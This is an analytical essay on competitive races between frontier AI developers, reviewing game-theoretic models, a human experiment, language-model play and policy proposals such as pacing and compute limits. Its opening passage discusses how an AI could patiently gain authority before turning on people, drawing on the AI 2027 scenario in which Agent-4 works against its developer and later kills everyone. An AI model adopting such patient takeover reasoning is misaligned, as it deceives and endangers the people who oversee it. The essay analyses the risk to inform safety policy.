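Today's models depend completely on things people control. A frontier model runs on chips that a company owns or rents, in a data center where technicians replace broken parts and a utility or an on-site plant supplies power. If a model copied itself to other servers, it would still need someone's hardware and electricity, and the owner would probably notice the cost of running a model that large. Without new chips from human-run factories, it would lose capacity as its hardware failed.

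This dependence makes an open revolt a bad plan, but it doesn't rule out a patient one. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 doesn't need to escape its data center, because OpenBrain keeps giving it more work and authority. A company may also be unwilling to shut down its best model, because it would lose revenue and fall behind its rivals. In the scenario, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 despite evidence that it is working against OpenBrain.

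The fictional AI needs people until the end of the industrial stage, when the United States has built enough robots to run the economy. It then kills everyone. If Binder is right that converting the economy to this kind of growth takes several years, a real system in that position would depend on human workers for that long. People could shut it down during that time if they recognized the danger and were willing to accept the losses from doing so.

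## How rivalry pushes developers towards speed

A developer that expects the winner to take everything will hurry even if no company could gain a permanent lead. Nobody can test that expectation before the race is over, so a developer that is wrong is unlikely to find out in time to slow down. Researchers have modelled such races to work out how much risk the competitors would accept and what would make them accept less.

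### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race in which each team chooses only how careful to be. Every team has a capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

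Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value of a rival's success to a team depends on "enmity". At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, while at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth the safety level times the enmity. But with n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of μ/(enmity × n), or at full safety if that exceeds 1.

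The table applies the paper's formulas to an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2. With these values, a difference in capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Number of teams | Risk of disaster if teams know nobody's capability | If each knows only its own | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

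When capabilities are public, the strongest team is careless if the second-best is close behind, and more teams make a close second more likely. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks. Adding teams can then make the race safer if capability matters enough to winning, because a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

In this calculation, how carefully the teams work depends on what they believe losing would mean for them, whether or not they are right. With three teams and public capabilities, the risk is 53% if they believe that the winner takes everything, and 32% if they believe that a rival's success would be worth half as much to them as their own.

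### Three developers and a shared risk

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantified this pressure in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the paper's scenario, three developers go through a takeoff. At full speed, each uses 45% of its compute to serve customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research.

Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. A year of this research at the 5% share cuts the danger at each later level of capability by almost two-thirds. Slower development gives this knowledge more time to accumulate before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also means more time exposed to models that are already dangerous. A catastrophe at one developer destroys the value of all three developers.

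If there is no catastrophe, the developers share half of the industry's final value equally and compete for the other half. Finishing earlier improves a developer's odds of winning that second half but doesn't guarantee it. A developer that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals wins it 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish together. This contest is much milder than one in which the winner takes everything.

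Gan then calculates how much a month of delay has to reduce the accumulated danger before a developer accepts it:

Required reduction = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits (0.25%), κ is the strength of the contest (7.5% per month of head start), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). With three developers, the result is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule that sets one research share for everybody, a reduction of 0.25% is enough, because nobody can gain on a rival by hurrying and the rule reflects the danger to all three developers. Each developer acting alone counts only a third of the danger it adds.

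| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing, contest half as strong | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three racing, head starts don't matter | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
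| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The last figure falls to about 4% if the developers also raise their safety share from 5% to 25%.

These results depend on assumed inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and assumed that racing developers use half of their compute for capability research. Gan then set κ to the value that makes them choose that share. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to cause such a race, but not whether it is that strong.

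If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, and the benefit of coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. No value of κ produces the assumed race if the full-speed risk is below about 12% or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months.

The 69-month result also assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, which would multiply it almost 2,900-fold. Chip factories and power grids are very unlikely to support that much growth. The size of the result is less believable than its direction, which is that developers that bear only part of the danger and gain from a head start will move faster than they would if they decided together.

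A developer that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a limit on all three would. If one developer cuts its research to 0.06% of its compute, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Applying the same limit to all three would reduce the risk by about four times as much.

### When rivals hold back

In both of these models, competitors make a single choice and stick to it, but real developers can watch one another and react. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in making AI safe, rises steadily but more slowly than a company can advance at full speed. While the more advanced company is above the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

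The companies can restrain each other by how they respond to a lead. While both are at the threshold, they advance only as fast as it rises. If one moves ahead, the other races until it has caught up, so the first company bears a higher risk of disaster for only a temporary lead.

Whether this works depends on how great the danger is. When the danger is low, both companies race. When it is high, racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium, meaning that at least one company could do better by changing course. In between, racing and restraint are both equilibria, so two identical companies could race simply because each expects the other to, or hold back because each expects restraint.

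Suppose both companies' profits grow by 20% a year when both race, but safety advances only half as fast as they do. If both slow to the pace of safety, their profits grow by 10% a year instead. Slowing down is then better for both if racing carries a disaster risk of more than about 10% a year. Each company may still be tempted to overtake the other, so an agreement to slow down might be stable only if the risk were even higher.

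Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that keeps a new model secret for longer can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information, because the teams in their analysis run a single race and can't punish anyone afterwards. Developers now release models every few months, which looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's version. But the end of a very fast takeoff could look more like a single race, since a developer might finish before its rivals could react.

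Roussel and colleagues model two states and likewise find that a pause can be stable if both fear a catastrophe enough. This depends on the harm each state perceives, which the researchers argue is rising. Their evidence includes warnings from researchers and a survey in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers had shown that it was safe and controllable. Polls are indirect evidence of what governments believe, though, and two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025.

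The same model also gives a reason for pessimism about a pause. States find it easier to pause when they doubt that superintelligence is possible. Rapid progress in AI probably makes them more afraid of losing control, which favors a pause, but it also makes them more confident that superintelligence is possible, which makes pausing harder.

### How people play the game

All these models assume that competitors calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and analyzed the choices of 338 people from 172 pairs.

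In each round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved a player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

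The table gives the average earnings of a player if both players in a pair always made the same choice and split the prize.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 units | 61 units |
| 60% | 59 units | 27 units |
| 90% | 59 units | 7 units |

At the two higher risk levels, a pair lost a lot of money if both players kept racing. Players in every group still often chose unsafe development.

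Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would choose the risky option less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no difference. A separate test of how willing people were to gamble didn't predict their choices either.

The other findings are weaker evidence because they come from exploratory analyses, done after the fact to find patterns. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. Among players who were level and had just chosen safe development, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one.

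Players who had fallen behind also chose unsafe development more often. When both players had just chosen safe development, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice fell by about a quarter for each step they were ahead. But this result is borderline (p = 0.048) and isn't statistically significant without an adjustment for players' first moves (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice while their rival played safe, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to make another. The evidence is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

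Every pair competed under the same rules, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without a rival. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit everyone. People might be even less careful when others share the harm.

### How language models play it

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, each playing as many races as 60 players would. People had chosen unsafe development 56% of the time over the first five rounds. The models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

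The models did not all respond the same way to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development in 33% of its decisions when it was last and in 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the prompt described its company's executive as someone who liked taking risks, it chose unsafe development less often in last place (50%) than in the lead (63%).

These differences may not reflect strategy, because a model can answer in the right format without following the game. Pham and colleagues checked this most thoroughly on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but got only 17% of the expected payoffs right. The results are a poor guide to how AI would act in a real race, but they suggest that anyone who uses a model to simulate a race, or asks it for advice about one, could get a different answer by changing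 the model or a sentence in the prompt.

### Which proposals reduce the reward for being first

On September 29, 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Each company promised to set up internal controls, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Dario Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, called it only "a start".

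In Gan's model the accord wouldn't slow the race, because a developer would gain just as much from speeding up as before. Audits could still lower the risk if they led developers to do more safety research. But when Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%, the developers put all their remaining compute into capability research, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. That response is unrealistically extreme, since it leaves no compute for paying customers. A weaker version is plausible, because a company that feels safer has less reason to go slowly.

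In July, employees of AI companies asked the American government, in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. The letter had more than 1,300 signatures by September, according to Fudenberg and Koh. If the tools let developers check on one another, each could slow down with less fear that a rival was secretly racing ahead, but the letter by itself doesn't change anyone's incentives.

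Amodei called for slower development in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. These statements are consistent with each company being willing to slow down if the others did. They are also easy to make, and none of them is binding.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

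Of these measures, the wait and the power to block training affect the race most directly. If AI research improves a developer's software in rounds of three months, the wait would stretch each round to five or six. An advantage that grows 20% per round would then take 19 to 23 months to double, instead of about 11. The wait would slow the leader's gains without removing the reward for being first, since developers could still hurry between waits. The power to block training could also reduce that reward, but only if developers believed the government would use it against the leader.

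A common limit on the compute that developers use for capability research would reduce the reward for speed the most. In Gan's model, it removes that reward completely because all developers finish together. The limit might also cost developers less than the model implies, because Gan leaves out revenue from customers. Chips no longer used for research would go to serving customers, and Anthropic's customers were short of capacity in 2026.

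Enforcing the limit would be difficult. Inspectors can't tell from outside a data center whether its chips are serving customers or testing a new training method. Even inside, the boundary is unclear, since a model that writes answers for customers can also write training data for its successor. A secret violation would be especially advantageous if everyone else obeyed. A limit on total compute would be easier to check, but it would also reduce the chips available to serve customers. Export controls restrict only one side, so they leave the others with as much reason to race as before.

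Gan also finds that developers would slow down voluntarily if all of them published their capability research immediately, because nobody could get ahead. Any delay in publishing, or any research a company kept private, would restore some of the competition. Foreign rivals could use the published findings too.

### The case against pacing

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes rules that serve the companies they're supposed to restrain. Other critics have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

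The concern is reasonable. If every developer is limited to the same share of its compute for research, the one with the most compute keeps its advantage, because a newcomer can't make up for a smaller fleet by devoting more of it to research. Required assessments also cost a small company a larger part of its budget. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and competitors could use these meetings to coordinate on other things.

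This conflict is sharper in the race models. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two racing developers and 75% with three, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. Their reasoning makes reduced competition part of the solution, but critics see it as the harm. Neither model includes the losses to customers when a few companies control the market, or the danger of concentrating so much power. A law that applied only to the largest developers and left enforcement to people outside the industry would answer only part of the objection.

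Slowing down also delays any benefits from AI. Gan's common rule maximizes the developers' own expected value, so it leaves out the benefits that patients or workers would wait for and the losses that a catastrophe would impose on everyone else. If the danger is small, the case for slowing down is weak, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model the companies then race even though they can see and respond to each other's moves.

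The other main objection concerns rivals who don't join. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as arguing that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. The institute pointed out that shortly after the call for a ban, Alibaba's chief executive announced plans for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

How much of its lead America would lose depends on the length of the delay and how Chinese developers respond. If China continued at full speed, a single delay of two or three months would erase between a quarter and three-quarters of the American lead of four to eight months. China might not keep up that speed, since its developers learn partly from American models and would have less to copy. But several such delays, or one lasting a year, could erase the whole lead unless Chinese developers slowed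 down as well.
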